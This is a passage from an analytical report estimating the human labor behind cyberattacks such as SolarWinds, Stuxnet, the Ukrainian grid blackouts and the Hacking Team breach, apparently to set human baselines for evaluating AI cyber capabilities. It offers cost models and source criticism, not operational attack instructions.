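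Neither analysis gives a payroll like Mango's, so the top-down estimate has to leave the headcount open. Black Basta attacked over 500 organizations between April 2022 and the end of 2024, or about 180 a year. For every ten full-time employees, the average rises by about 100 hours:

**10 × 1,840 ÷ 180 = 102 hours**

A staff of 30 would therefore mean about 300 hours per victim, not counting affiliates' hours. This estimate also excludes the time the founders spent at Conti learning and building what they later relied on.

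### A thousand engineers at SolarWinds

The best-known headcount for a state operation comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told a Senate committee in February 2021 that the SolarWinds attack took "at least a thousand very skilled, capable engineers". The attackers, probably Russian, broke into SolarWinds, a US software company, and hid malicious code in an update to Orion, its program for monitoring networks. About 18,000 customers were exposed, and Route Fifty's *At least 1,000 engineers worked on supply chain hack, tech exec says* (2021) reports that the hack affected nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

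SolarWinds traced the first unauthorized access to 4 September 2019, and the operation became public on 13 December 2020. That is 466 days, or about 67 weeks. If 1,000 people had worked full time throughout, the labor would come to:

**1,000 × 67 × 40 = 2.7 million hours**

Smith didn't claim that all 1,000 people worked full time. If each worked on the operation for only two weeks, the total would be 80,000 hours, about 3% of the 2.7 million hours for full-time work. Smith gave the number of people but not how much time each spent, so either total is consistent with the claim. The hours per victim are even less certain, because they also depend on who counts as a victim. Dividing the full-time total by the 109 affected agencies and companies gives about 25,000 hours each, while dividing it by the 18,000 exposed customers gives 150.

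Microsoft's estimate was a judgment by its own staff, and the press accounts give no calculation behind it. *SolarWinds hack result of a "multi-decade" effort by cyber attackers* (Devanesan, 2021) quotes Smith as saying that they asked themselves how many engineers had probably worked on the attack. The malicious code was only 4,032 lines long, according to National Technology News' *Microsoft Says Thousands Behind SolarWinds Hack*. At 2.7 million hours, that would be 660 hours per line, so most of the 1,000 people must have done other work, such as running servers or working inside victims' networks. Microsoft was also one of the companies attacked, which gave it a reason to prefer a high estimate, since a breach by a large team is less embarrassing.

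Few people seem to have tested Smith's estimate of 1,000. The heads of FireEye and CrowdStrike testified at the same hearing, but in Route Fifty's account they discussed whether Russia was responsible, not how many people it had used. Smith had made the same claim earlier that month on *60 Minutes*, and SiliconANGLE (2021) criticized that report for leaving out evidence of a second, Chinese group of hackers. Smith said the estimate drew on everything Microsoft had seen. If that included the second group's activity, the estimate may cover more than one operation.

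The headline of Devanesan's article attributes the hack to a "multi-decade" effort. If that is right, some of the labor went into tools and training that existed long before September 2019 and served many other operations, so it is also unclear how much of that labor to count toward this intrusion.

### RAND's five categories

RAND, a US research organization, also describes a group of 1,000. RAND (2024) studied how AI companies could protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft. It sorted possible attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The hours in the last column, which are not RAND's, assume full-time work and take "several days" to mean three to five, "several weeks" three to eight, "several months" three to six, and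 "years" two to five.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Implied hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 24–40 |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy opportunities | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 120–320 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 5,000–10,000 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million | 200,000 |
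| OC5: the top agencies' highest priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 4–10 million |

RAND consulted experts to develop the categories, which are rough thresholds on a continuous scale. The categories describe how capable an operation is, so an OC4 operation doesn't need exactly 100 people if it can do what 100 people could. Insiders fall into OC3 even when they work alone, because they already have access. The table is useful as a shared vocabulary, but it isn't evidence of how many people worked on any real intrusion.

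Conti belongs in OC3 as a world-renowned criminal group, but its average of 320 hours per victim is at the top of the OC2 range. RAND allows for this by placing a capable group's untargeted or low-priority attacks in OC2. The SolarWinds attack would be close to OC5 if the 1,000 engineers Microsoft estimated had worked on it full time, but below the hours for OC4 if each had worked for two weeks.

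The budgets don't convert reliably into hours either. Spread over 100 people, the OC4 budget comes to $100,000 each for the year, which is less than the average US salary for a penetration tester ($125,034), and the budget also has to cover costs such as servers. At Conti's average wage, though, 100 people would cost only $2.2 million.

RAND also warns against estimating the cost of a state's attack as if the state had to start from nothing. State agencies reuse their tools and infrastructure many times, so one more attack costs them much less than developing the capability did. Reuse also reduces the hours needed per attack. The breakout program, for example, took 30 hours to write but could then be used on any number of victims.

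### When more people save time

Adding people shortens an intrusion only if they can work at the same time. Suppose an intrusion takes one person 60 hours. For 20 of those hours, each step depends on what she learned in the previous one, so a colleague couldn't start the next step early. She spends the other 40 hours searching through files, which any number of people can share. If coordination took no time, two people would finish in 40 hours and four in 30, but even a hundred would need more than 20.

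In practice they have to agree on who searches what and report what they find. If every member spends an hour talking to every other member, the time for a team of *n* people becomes:

**elapsed working hours = 20 + 40 ÷ n + (n − 1)**

**expert-hours = 60 + n × (n − 1)**

| People | Elapsed working hours | Expert-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 41 | 62 |
| 4 | 33 | 72 |
| 8 | 32 | 116 |
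| 16 | 37.5 | 300 |

Going from four people to eight cuts elapsed time by one hour but adds 44 hours of labor. Sixteen people take longer than four. The table counts no idle time for the rest of the team during the 20 hours when only one person can work. Avoiding idle time is easier for a gang with other victims to attack than for a team hired for a single target.

A manager can reduce the time spent on coordination. If seven people each talk for an hour only to one coordinator, the conversations take 14 expert-hours, compared with 56 if all eight people talk to each other for an hour. Conti seems to have worked somewhat like this, since Gray and colleagues found that the five best-connected users in the main chats were all managers. But this arrangement fails when the manager is slow. Krebs on Security found pleas for money to cover overdue server and domain bills several times a week, and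 Mango complained that staff sometimes left victims without an answer for half a day.

Working in shifts can save calendar time even when the steps have to be done in order. Three people on eight-hour shifts can finish a 24-hour sequence in one day, while one person working eight hours a day would need three days. The total labor is still 24 hours, plus any time they spend briefing each other.

Specialization can also reduce the total labor. Someone who tests malware every day should do it faster than a hacker who does it twice a year, just as the maintainers in METR's study fixed problems in their own software much faster than outside contractors did. A group may therefore spend fewer hours per victim than one capable person would need to do the same work alone, even counting time spent on coordination.

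## Why do some campaigns take months or years?

A ransomware crew can get from entry to encryption within a day, while some state operations run for years. Attackers may spend those years preparing before they enter, learning how the victim's systems work once inside, or waiting, which, unlike the other two, takes almost no labor.

### Finding a flaw and writing an exploit

Some attackers prepare by finding a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw with no publicly released fix, and writing an exploit for it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyze data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, held by a group of developers they call BUSBY. For 159 of the exploits, they could compare the date when someone found the flaw with the date when the exploit fully worked.

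| Time from finding the flaw to a working exploit | Share of the 159 exploits |
|---|---|
| A week or less | 31% |
| 31 days or less | 71% |
| More than 90 days | 10% |
| More than a year | About 3% |

The median exploit took 22 days, but individual exploits took from one day to 955. Ablon and Bogart count the exploits in each ten-day range of duration, and these counts imply a mean of at least about 44 days, twice the median. The 12 slowest exploits account for about half of all the days.

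These figures are elapsed days, not days of labor. Developers who couldn't get an exploit to work within a month or so might pass it to a colleague or set it aside until a customer asked for it. Other exploits took a long time because they had to combine several flaws or work on several versions of a program. The two slowest, which took two years or more, had reliability problems, and one of them worked well in the lab but not outside it.

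The records leave out the search for the flaw, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals involved in such work how long it takes. One company said its searches took about a month on average and rarely more than two months. Another estimated two to three weeks. Setting up the tools usually takes longest. An automated search can then find a flaw within seconds, while someone reading code by hand may need months. Researchers who find nothing after a few weeks often set the product aside, but one group had been looking at the same product for 18 months.

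To estimate the cost of an exploit, Ablon and Bogart take 30 days for the search and 22 for the exploit, and convert them into working days at 261 a year. With eight-hour days, one developer's labor comes to:

**(30 + 22) × 261 ÷ 365 × 8 = 297 hours**

At a salary of $150,000 plus 40% overhead, that costs about $30,000. The estimate assumes that the developer works on nothing else, so it is too high for exploits that were set aside for months. But leaving out failed searches and using the median time to write the exploit instead of the mean both make it too low.

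In McQueen's model, an expert with no known vulnerability to use waits 21 days for a new one and an exploit for it. By Ablon and Bogart's figures, finding a flaw and writing the exploit herself would take about 52 days. Waiting is quicker and takes almost no labor, but the victim can also read about the new flaw and fix it. A zero-day she found herself might stay secret for years. BUSBY's exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before someone else found and published the flaw. If she used the exploit on 50 victims in that time, the 297 hours of work would come to about six per victim.

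Developing exploits takes too little time to explain why some campaigns last for years. At 52 days each, three exploits developed one after another would take about five months. Many attackers skip this work because they use flaws that are already public.

### Nineteen months before a six-hour blackout

Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid show how long attackers may spend inside a network learning how it works. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer reconstructs both attacks from forensic reports and interviews and attributes them to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russia's military intelligence service.

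| Date | What happened | Time since the first emails |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2014 | Sandworm sends emails with malicious attachments to energy companies' staff, and someone opens one | None |
| October 2014 | A security company reports that Sandworm is using a zero-day against energy providers | 5 months |
| 23 December 2015 | The hackers disconnect about 30 substations, and 230,000 people lose power for up to six hours | 19 months |
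| 17 December 2016 | Sandworm's malware cuts off a substation near Kyiv for 75 minutes | 31 months |

In Maschmeyer's account, the hackers needed five months to get from the companies' office computers to the systems that control physical equipment, then spent 14 months learning how to operate that equipment. By that point they had access to a program that staff use to monitor and run machinery. This access wasn't enough to cause a blackout, but it let them study the equipment through the program's displays. On the day of the attack they entered the commands by hand.

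An intruder who wants to steal files from an office network doesn't need to know how to run a substation. One of CISA's red teams controlled a domain controller about two weeks after entry, but that access would not have taught the team how to run one.

Sandworm spent the next 12 months learning more about substations and writing malware that could operate them. Park and Walstrom (2017), in *Cyberattack on Critical Infrastructure*, describe the malware as tailor-made, with the grid equipment's communication protocols built in. In theory it could have caused lasting damage. But Sandworm had misunderstood how the equipment reads network addresses, so some of the commands had no effect, and engineers restored the power by switching to manual control. The two attacks took 31 months in total, including the 19 months before the first blackout.

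The 14 months of learning are the time between two events, and nobody has a log of what the hackers did each day. The date of the October 2014 milestone is also uncertain, because a security company's report shows when the company noticed an activity, which may be well after the hackers began it.

Park and Walstrom also date the start of the campaign to May 2014, but think the malware was probably on the utilities' systems for only about six months before the first blackout. During that time, the hackers explored the control networks and collected passwords that grid operators used to work remotely. Both accounts could be right if the hackers lost their early access and had to get in again, or if the early emails reached other systems, though neither account reports that either happened.

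The difference matters for an estimate of labor. At 1,840 hours a year, one person working full time would put in about 2,900 hours over 19 months but only 920 over six. Five people would put in about 14,600 or 4,600 hours. Both totals are upper limits for a team of five, and the actual team size is also unknown.

The hackers also had other targets, which probably took up at least some of the 19 months. Maschmeyer notes that Sandworm tried to compromise a Ukrainian media company in 2015. Park and Walstrom report that investigators also found the malware from the first grid attack at a mining company and the state railway.

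### Why going faster has a price

Maschmeyer argues that sabotage by hacking is slow because it depends on secrecy and on systems that someone else designed. Attackers have to learn how those systems work, find flaws in them, and stay hidden, because a victim who notices the attackers can remove them. He calls the resulting trade-off between speed, intensity and control a trilemma.

Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it produces effects. Intensity combines how severe the effects are with how many targets they reach. Control is how far the attackers can direct the target system and what happens to it. Maschmeyer judges control by whether the victim discovers the attackers early, whether the intended effects occur, how quickly the victim reverses them, and whether the attack harms anyone else.

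An attacker who improves one of the three tends to lose on the others. An attacker who spends less time on reconnaissance makes more mistakes, and so has less control. Reaching more systems gives more people a chance to notice the intrusion. An attacker who wants to avoid both problems has to work slowly.

| Operation in Ukraine | Time from start to effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Staff restored the systems from backups before election day |
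| First blackout, 2015 | 19 months | Power back within six hours |
| Second blackout, 2016 | 31 months | Power back within 75 minutes, and no lasting damage |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a massive scale, but spread beyond the hackers' control |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Spread was controlled, but the effects were minor |

The difference between NotPetya and BadRabbit fits the theory well. Both were malware, and the hackers spent twice as long on BadRabbit, whose effects were smaller but better controlled. The second blackout also fits, because Sandworm tried to do more damage than in 2015, took longer, and lost control sooner.

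However, five operations against one country are a small sample, and they differed in more than one way. For example, Sandworm built NotPetya from existing malware, so the six months don't include all the labor behind it. Maschmeyer's theory is also about disruption and damage. The trade-off may be weaker for espionage, because a spy who only wants to copy documents doesn't have to learn how to run a power station. But Maschmeyer also expected the trade-off to be weaker in Ukraine than elsewhere, because the Russian hackers knew the language and much of the industrial equipment was Russian. Attackers without those advantages may need longer.

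If the trade-off holds, the labor for a sabotage task depends on how reliably the attack has to work. Suppose a team can spend 500 hours on an attack with a 25% chance of success, or 1,500 hours on one with a 75% chance. Both average 2,000 hours per success, but the quicker attack fails three times as often, and each failure may warn the victim. An evaluator estimating the human time for this task would have to decide which attack to measure, since one takes three times as long as the other.

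### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010. Maschmeyer, citing forensic evidence, says Stuxnet took five years to develop, but the labor involved is much harder to estimate.

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) analyzes the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides. Her summary for policymakers, International Security's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, attributes most of the cost to skilled labor rather than technology. That labor includes hackers who find and exploit zero-days and nuclear engineers who understand enrichment and how to disrupt it.

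Slayton considers intelligence the largest expense. The attackers had to know, for example, how the plant's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. People who run industrial equipment often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so hackers can't copy it from a computer. Someone has to get it through traditional espionage, which is expensive and risky. A count of the programmers' hours would therefore miss much of the labor. The policy summary gives no headcount or hours for any of this work, so it supports a ranking of the costs but not a total.

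Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, does give a total. In this master's thesis, the US Army officer assumes that ten people worked on Stuxnet for four years at an average government salary of $87,644. He adds computing costs and $20,000 for one centrifuge, then raises everything by 25% for secrecy:

**($3,505,760 + $242,032 + $20,000) × 1.25 = $4.7 million**

Salaries make up 93% of Malone's estimate before the secrecy charge. This agrees with Slayton's finding that labor is the main cost, but it is only a weak test of that finding because Malone included few other costs. He calls the estimate very rough. It also includes only one centrifuge, which seems too few, since he cites a report that the attackers tested the code on live centrifuge systems.

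Malone also quotes the security company Symantec, whose staff analyzed the code and estimated that a core team of five to ten people had developed it over six months. The estimate excludes management, quality checks and the people who built test systems. In 2013 Symantec published evidence of an earlier version, which may be why the five-year figure is so much longer than six months.

At the other extreme, Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* repeats a press claim that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to develop. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, calls this an eyebrow-raising and "almost throwaway" remark. The table converts the three estimates into hours, at 1,840 hours a year. The last row assumes that the whole $1 billion was spent on people who each cost about $118,000 a year, the cost per person of Malone's team with all his additions.

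| Estimate | What it assumes | Implied hours |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 5 to 10 people for six months, core development only | 4,600–9,200 |
| Malone | 10 people for four years | 73,600 |
| Press claim | $1 billion, all spent on labor | 16 million |

The first two estimates are compatible if most of the labor was outside core development. The third is more than 200 times Malone's, and without a breakdown of the billion it is weak evidence of labor.

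Malone and Slayton also disagree about which side paid more. Malone calculates that the defense spent about $7 for every dollar spent on the attack, while Slayton concludes that the attack probably cost far more than the defense. Much of the disagreement may come from what they count. For the defense budget, Malone estimates all of Iran's spending on nuclear security, including physical protection. His attack budget has no separate item for espionage, which Slayton considers the main expense. Adding, say, 50 intelligence officers for two years would raise his labor total from 73,600 hours to 257,600.

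Stuxnet also took so much work because the attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary equipment failure. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analyst's estimate that "well over 50 percent" of the development cost went into hiding the attack. If the analyst is right, attackers willing to break the centrifuges openly could have done it for less than half the development cost, but they would have revealed the sabotage at once and Iran could have responded sooner. Malone's 25%, which comes from a book about military aircraft, is the overhead of running a secret project, not the cost of hiding an attack.

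### What intruders wait for

When nobody is working on a target, the attackers are often waiting for something, and more labor can shorten only some kinds of waiting. The last column of this table is inferred from the nature of each wait.

| What the intruder waits for | Example | What could shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's action | An employee has to open an attachment | Contacting more people, with a greater risk that one reports it |
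| Useful credentials | CISA's red team needed an administrator to sign in to a machine it controlled | Taking over more machines |
| A quiet hour | A ransomware crew waits until the office is empty | Accepting a greater risk of interruption |
| Orders | A state group holds access in case of a conflict | A decision by its superiors |

The first three waits usually last hours, days or weeks, but waiting for orders can last for years. The best-known example is the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, CISA and other government agencies warned that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt US water, energy and other infrastructure in a crisis.

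Suppose a hacker spends 200 hours getting into a network and learning her way around, then two hours a month checking that her access still works. She will have worked 224 hours after one year and 320 after five, compared with 9,200 hours for five years of full-time work. The five-year campaign lasts five times as long as the one-year campaign but takes only 43% more labor. Over the five years, she is active for less than 1% of the calendar hours.

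Keeping access sometimes takes more work. If a company replaces the compromised equipment or changes its passwords, the intruder has to repeat some earlier steps. CISA's red team, for example, had to rebuild its access after defenders had reduced it to four machines. A spy may also return regularly to copy new documents, which takes more work than a simple check. In the long BRICKSTORM intrusions, the intruders had good reason to keep a foothold even after they had copied what they first came for, because keeping it took little effort and new material kept appearing on the network.

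Without evidence of orders, an investigator can easily mistake this kind of waiting for learning. The two Ukrainian blackouts came within days of Christmas. A Ukrainian official speculated to Maschmeyer that the second was timed to cause psychological distress. If so, the hackers may have been ready earlier and waited for the date. Maschmeyer found no evidence that either attack was coordinated with Russia's military or diplomatic moves, but the hackers could still have waited for approval or a suitable day.

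### What timestamps reveal about working hours

The APT1 logins mostly fell in office hours, which shows that login timestamps can help distinguish some of the waiting from the work. A two-week gap in such logins probably means that nobody was working on that victim from inside its network during that time.

The timestamps from Ukraine are less informative. The hackers entered the commands for the first blackout by hand, so someone was working when it began at 3:30 p.m. on a Wednesday. About 90 minutes later, they tried to delete the data on the affected computers. The second blackout began at 11:53 p.m. on a Saturday, but malware carried it out, so the hackers may not have been working then.

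Vacations may also slow the work. BUSBY's researchers found only eight of 192 vulnerabilities in August, compared with the 16 expected if discoveries were spread evenly over the year. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the researchers may have been on summer vacation or at security conferences. But the dip is weak evidence, because they calculate a 20% chance of seeing such a low count in some month of the year. It is more convincing if one expected August to be quiet before looking at the data.

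Work that leaves no timestamps on the victim's systems is the larger problem. During a two-week gap in the logins, the intruders might have been on vacation or might each have spent 80 hours studying stolen manuals. Much of the work in the Ukrainian case was learning how equipment worked, so a count of logins could miss a large part of the labor.

### Does a long campaign mean a difficult target?

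A team with many targets can take months over each one even if none is difficult, so a two-year campaign does not necessarily mean the task was extremely hard. Suppose five people each work 40 hours a week and have 20 targets that need 300 hours each. If they attack one target at a time, each target takes a week and a half. If they divide every week equally among all 20, each takes 30 weeks. The labor per target is the same, but to an investigator who sees only one victim, the second campaign would appear 20 times as long as the first.

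Low priority has a similar effect. BUSBY's developers left some exploits unfinished for months because no customer needed them. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's election commission had a deadline. Ukraine announced the election unexpectedly in March 2014, and the hackers attacked on 21 May, four days before the vote. The two months therefore reflect the election date as much as the difficulty of the target. If the vote had been a year away, the same hackers might have taken longer and found out about the backups.

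There is a serious argument on the other side. Every month inside a network gives the victim another chance to notice, so intruders should stay only as long as they need to. If the chance of losing access is 5% a month, the probability of still having it after 19 months is:

**0.95¹⁹ = 0.38**

An intruder who was ready after six months would have had a 74% chance of still having access. Waiting another 13 months would cut that chance roughly in half, which makes little sense unless the extra time is useful. That is good reason to believe Sandworm needed at least some of its 19 months to learn.

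But the argument depends heavily on the risk of discovery. If that risk is 1% a month, an intruder has an 83% chance of keeping access for 19 months, so waiting is much less risky. Discovery also doesn't always end an intrusion. All the utilities in the first Ukrainian attack had discovered the compromise months before the blackout, and none of them acted on it. An intruder with several hidden ways back in also loses less when the victim finds one.

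What the attackers built or got wrong is better evidence of a campaign's difficulty than its length. Sandworm needed detailed knowledge of grid equipment to build its malware for the second blackout, and it still made a mistake with the addresses after 31 months of work. Volt Typhoon's five years of access don't show that its task was difficult, because the group could have been ready to act in the first year.

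## How can the hours behind a whole intrusion be estimated?

Intruders rarely publish how many hours they worked. An exception is the hacker known as Phineas Fisher, who in 2015 broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies. Fisher copied more than 400 gigabytes of emails, contracts and source code, and published a guide to the attack the following April. According to Motherboard (2016), Fisher claimed to have been inside the network for six weeks and to have spent about 100 hours moving around it and getting the data.

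Six weeks are 1,008 hours, so the active share is:

**100 ÷ 1,008 = 9.9%**

Someone working 40-hour weeks would have put in 240 hours over the same period, so Fisher worked about 42% of full-time hours, or 17 hours a week.

### What do the 100 hours cover?

iTnews' *How a lone hacker cracked Hacking Team* reports that, before breaking in, Fisher gathered information about the company and then spent two weeks developing an exploit. Motherboard's wording suggests that the 100 hours exclude this preparation, but Naked Security's *How Hacking Team got hacked* states that "the whole process took 100 hours". In the sentence these outlets quote from the guide, Fisher writes only that one person can undo years of a company's work with 100 hours of work, which fits either reading.

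The table counts only the two weeks of exploit development as preparation, because none of the accounts gives a time for the earlier research.

| What the 100 hours cover | Preparation | Work inside the network | Total | Active share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work inside, after two full-time weeks of preparation | 80 hours | 100 hours | 180 hours | 9.9% |
| Everything, with half-time preparation | 40 hours | 60 hours | 100 hours | 6.0% |
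| Everything, with full-time preparation | 80 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | 2.0% |

The last row is hard to believe. Inside the network, Fisher took control of the company's main Windows systems, spied on its administrators and reached source code on a separate network, which is a lot to do in 20 hours. Motherboard's reading seems more likely, but the active share could well be 6%.

Fisher's claim is also weak evidence. Motherboard noted that nobody could verify the details of the guide, and the company declined to comment. The figure of 100 hours is round, and Fisher published it nine months after the attack. Fisher also had a reason to keep it low, because the guide urged readers to attack other companies and presented the figure as proof that an underdog could win. The students at Chalmers underestimated their working time although they had report forms and no such motive.

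The elapsed time is on firmer ground. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* gives these dates from sealed court documents:

| Date in 2015 | What happened | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Fisher breaks in | 0 |
| 6 June | Fisher gets into two administrators' computers and takes 290 gigabytes, most of the stolen data | 15 |
| 21 June | Fisher reaches the source code | 30 |
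| 4 July | Fisher takes the source code | 43 |
| 5 July | Fisher publishes the files | 44 |

Over 44 days, the active share would be 9.5%, almost the same as before. Fisher told Motherboard that by the end there was nothing else to steal, so the intrusion had hardly any of the idle time that lowers the active share in long espionage cases.

The number of people is uncertain too. The Italian investigators attributed the attack to "an organization", while Fisher claimed to have worked alone. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, notes that the investigations never settled the question. If three people had shared the 100 hours, the average active share per person would be 3.3%. If each had worked 100 hours, that share would still be 9.9%, but the labor inside the network would total 300 hours.

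### Adding preparation and shared tools

Multiplying people, elapsed time and active share gives only the labor inside the network. A fuller estimate adds preparation and a share of the work on tools:

**H = P + N × T × s + S ÷ k**

- **H** is the total labor behind one intrusion, in expert-hours.
- **P** is the preparation for this victim alone, such as studying its staff and systems.
- **N** is the number of people who work inside the victim's network.
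- **T** is the elapsed time inside the network, in hours around the clock.
- **s** is the average active share of those people over that time.
- **S** is the labor spent on tools and infrastructure that serve several victims.
- **k** is the number of victims they serve.

Each hour should go into only one term. A programmer who maintains a gang's malware belongs in S, not N. An exploit written for one victim belongs in P. If Fisher's exploit took 80 hours and worked only against Hacking Team, the total is 180 hours on Motherboard's reading. If Fisher had also used it against nine other companies, it would add only eight hours per victim, and the total for Hacking Team would be 108 hours.

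### From dwell time to hours

For one operator with no preparation or shared tools, the formula reduces to T × s. The table applies three active shares to Mandiant's median dwell times.

| Active share | 14 days, the median for all cases | 122 days, the median for espionage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 hours | 29 hours |
| 3% | 10 hours | 88 hours |
| 10% | 34 hours | 293 hours |

The 10% is based only on the Hacking Team case. The 1%, or less than two hours a week, is an assumption for someone who has many other targets or has already finished most of the work. The 3% is roughly the geometric mean of the two.

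Using the same active share for both dwell times assumes that the work grows in proportion to the time, but it may instead depend mostly on what the intruder wants to do. If a job takes 100 hours in either case, the active share is 30% over 14 days and 3.4% over 122 days. An intruder in a hurry could reach 30% by working about seven hours every day.

Real intrusions probably fall between these two extremes, so it makes sense to count a smaller share of the dwell time as work when the dwell time is longer. Counting 10% of 14 days and 3% of 122 days gives estimates of 34 and 88 hours. The longer intrusion lasts almost nine times as long as the shorter one but takes less than three times the labor.

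### Which input changes the estimate most?

Suppose three people spend 14 days in a network with an active share of 3%. They prepared for 40 hours, and their tools took 2,000 hours to build and serve 50 victims. The estimate is:

**H = 40 + 3 × 336 × 0.03 + 2,000 ÷ 50 = 110 hours**

With a dwell time of 122 days, the middle term rises from 30 hours to 264 and the total rises to 344. Only the dwell times come from incident data. The other values are assumptions, so the table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

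| Input changed | Range | Total for 14 days | Total for 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (P) | 10 to 160 hours | 80 to 230 hours | 314 to 464 hours |
| People (N) | 1 to 5 | 90 to 130 hours | 168 to 519 hours |
| Active share (s) | 1% to 10% | 90 to 181 hours | 168 to 958 hours |
| Work on shared tools (S) | 300 to 10,000 hours | 76 to 270 hours | 310 to 504 hours |
| Victims sharing the tools (k) | 500 down to 5 | 74 to 470 hours | 308 to 704 hours |

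The number of victims matters most for the short intrusion, where the active share changes the estimate by only a factor of two, but the active share matters most for the long one. An analyst studying a ransomware crew would therefore learn more from a good count of its victims than from its login times, while login times would be more useful for studying a spy who stays for months.

For an attack built from scratch, k is one, and the 14-day estimate rises from 110 hours to 2,070.

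Several inputs can be wrong at once. If every input is at its low value, the 14-day estimate is 14 hours, and if every input is at its high value, it is about 2,300. Such extremes are unlikely when the errors are independent, because some will cancel out. For independent errors of a factor of two in the number of people and five in the active share, a typical combined error is well below the worst case of ten:

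**e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 5)²) = 5.8**

Estimates of the team's size and of how hard it worked may not be independent, though. Someone impressed by a long campaign might overestimate both.

### Do other figures agree?

The estimate for one operator ranges from three to 34 hours. Three hours is too short for most complete intrusions, since the Chalmers students needed about four hours for a single breach, but it might be enough for someone who logs in with a stolen password and copies one folder. Thirty-four hours is slightly below the 40 to 80 hours each tester spends on a typical penetration test, which also includes work that an intruder would skip.

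The 110-hour estimate is near the bottom of the 104 to 810 hours per victim estimated from Conti's payroll. Conti's figure is expected to be higher because it includes time spent on attacks that failed. These sources share no data with the Hacking Team case, so the similar size of the figures is somewhat reassuring. But the 110-hour estimate depends on assumed values, and other reasonable assumptions would have given 50 or 300 hours.

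For much larger attacks, we can compare the formula with expert estimates. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten security experts at Google how many days of work it would take a Google security specialist of median skill, working without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, SolarWinds and the attack on the HSE. The experts were given a description of each phase and estimated a range of days for it, any direct expenses, and their confidence in the estimate. Two experts independently estimated each of seven attacks and could then revise their figures after reading each other's reasoning. One expert estimated each of the other six, and a second commented.

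The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000. The last column converts them back, at 1,840 hours a year.

| Phase | Average share of the attack's cost | Average cost | Implied hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | $44,800 | 165 |
| Preparing malware and exploits | 35.9% | $206,700 | 761 |
| Delivering them to the victim | 8.3% | $15,800 | 58 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 9.8% | $19,300 | 71 |
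| Installing a lasting foothold | 3.2% | $8,300 | 31 |
| Setting up remote control | 6.4% | $17,300 | 64 |
| Reaching the objective | 17.6% | $525,000 | 1,932 |

Reconnaissance and preparing malware and exploits account for 55% of the cost on average. Much of this work would leave no trace in the victim's network, so an estimate based on dwell time alone could miss more than half of the labor.

The total cost of an average attack is less clear. Rodriguez and colleagues say the averages for the two most common bottlenecks cover only attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck, meaning it took at least 10% of the resources. But four of the seven percentages are below 10%, and all seven add up to about 100%, so they look like averages over all 13 attacks. If the dollar figures are also averages over all 13, an average attack took about 3,100 hours. Without SolarWinds, the average for the last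 phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and using that lower figure reduces the total to about 1,200 hours.

The two averages for the last phase also give a rough idea of how much work the experts thought SolarWinds required. If they cover all 13 attacks, the last phase of SolarWinds cost:

**13 × $525,000 − 12 × $16,500 = $6.6 million**

That is about 24,000 hours, or 13 people for a year. If the averages cover only the five attacks in which this phase was a bottleneck, the result is about 9,400 hours, or five people for a year. Both figures are far below the 80,000 hours that the 1,000 engineers in Microsoft's estimate would have worked in two weeks. The Google experts estimated the time needed to repeat an attack whose methods were already known, which should take less work than inventing it. Even so, their estimates are a reason to doubt that 1,000 people worked on SolarWinds for long.

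### Should failed attempts count?

The formula covers one successful intrusion. The total should include time spent on dead ends within that intrusion, because the intruder couldn't have known in advance which route would work. Failed attacks on other companies are left out because they weren't part of the work needed to get into this one, though they do count towards the total effort that goes into crime.

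In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had to account for failed attempts in estimating how many attacks a ransomware group makes per year, using the example of a group of ten that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. An attempt starts when the group tries to break into a particular company through a weakness it has already found, so scanning the internet for possible victims isn't part of the attempt.

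They estimated the number in three ways:

- **Capacity:** A completed attack takes ten person-days. Half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take the full ten and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, which the researchers round up to five. If six of the ten members carry out attacks, they could manage six attempts a week. Allowing for waiting and coordination, the researchers cut this to three, or about 150 a year.
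- **Past successes:** Each person seems to manage three or four successful attacks a year. If 10% of attempts succeed, that means about 35 attempts per person and 350 for the group.
- **Income:** The group may need one ransom a month to stay motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, it has to make 400 attempts a year.

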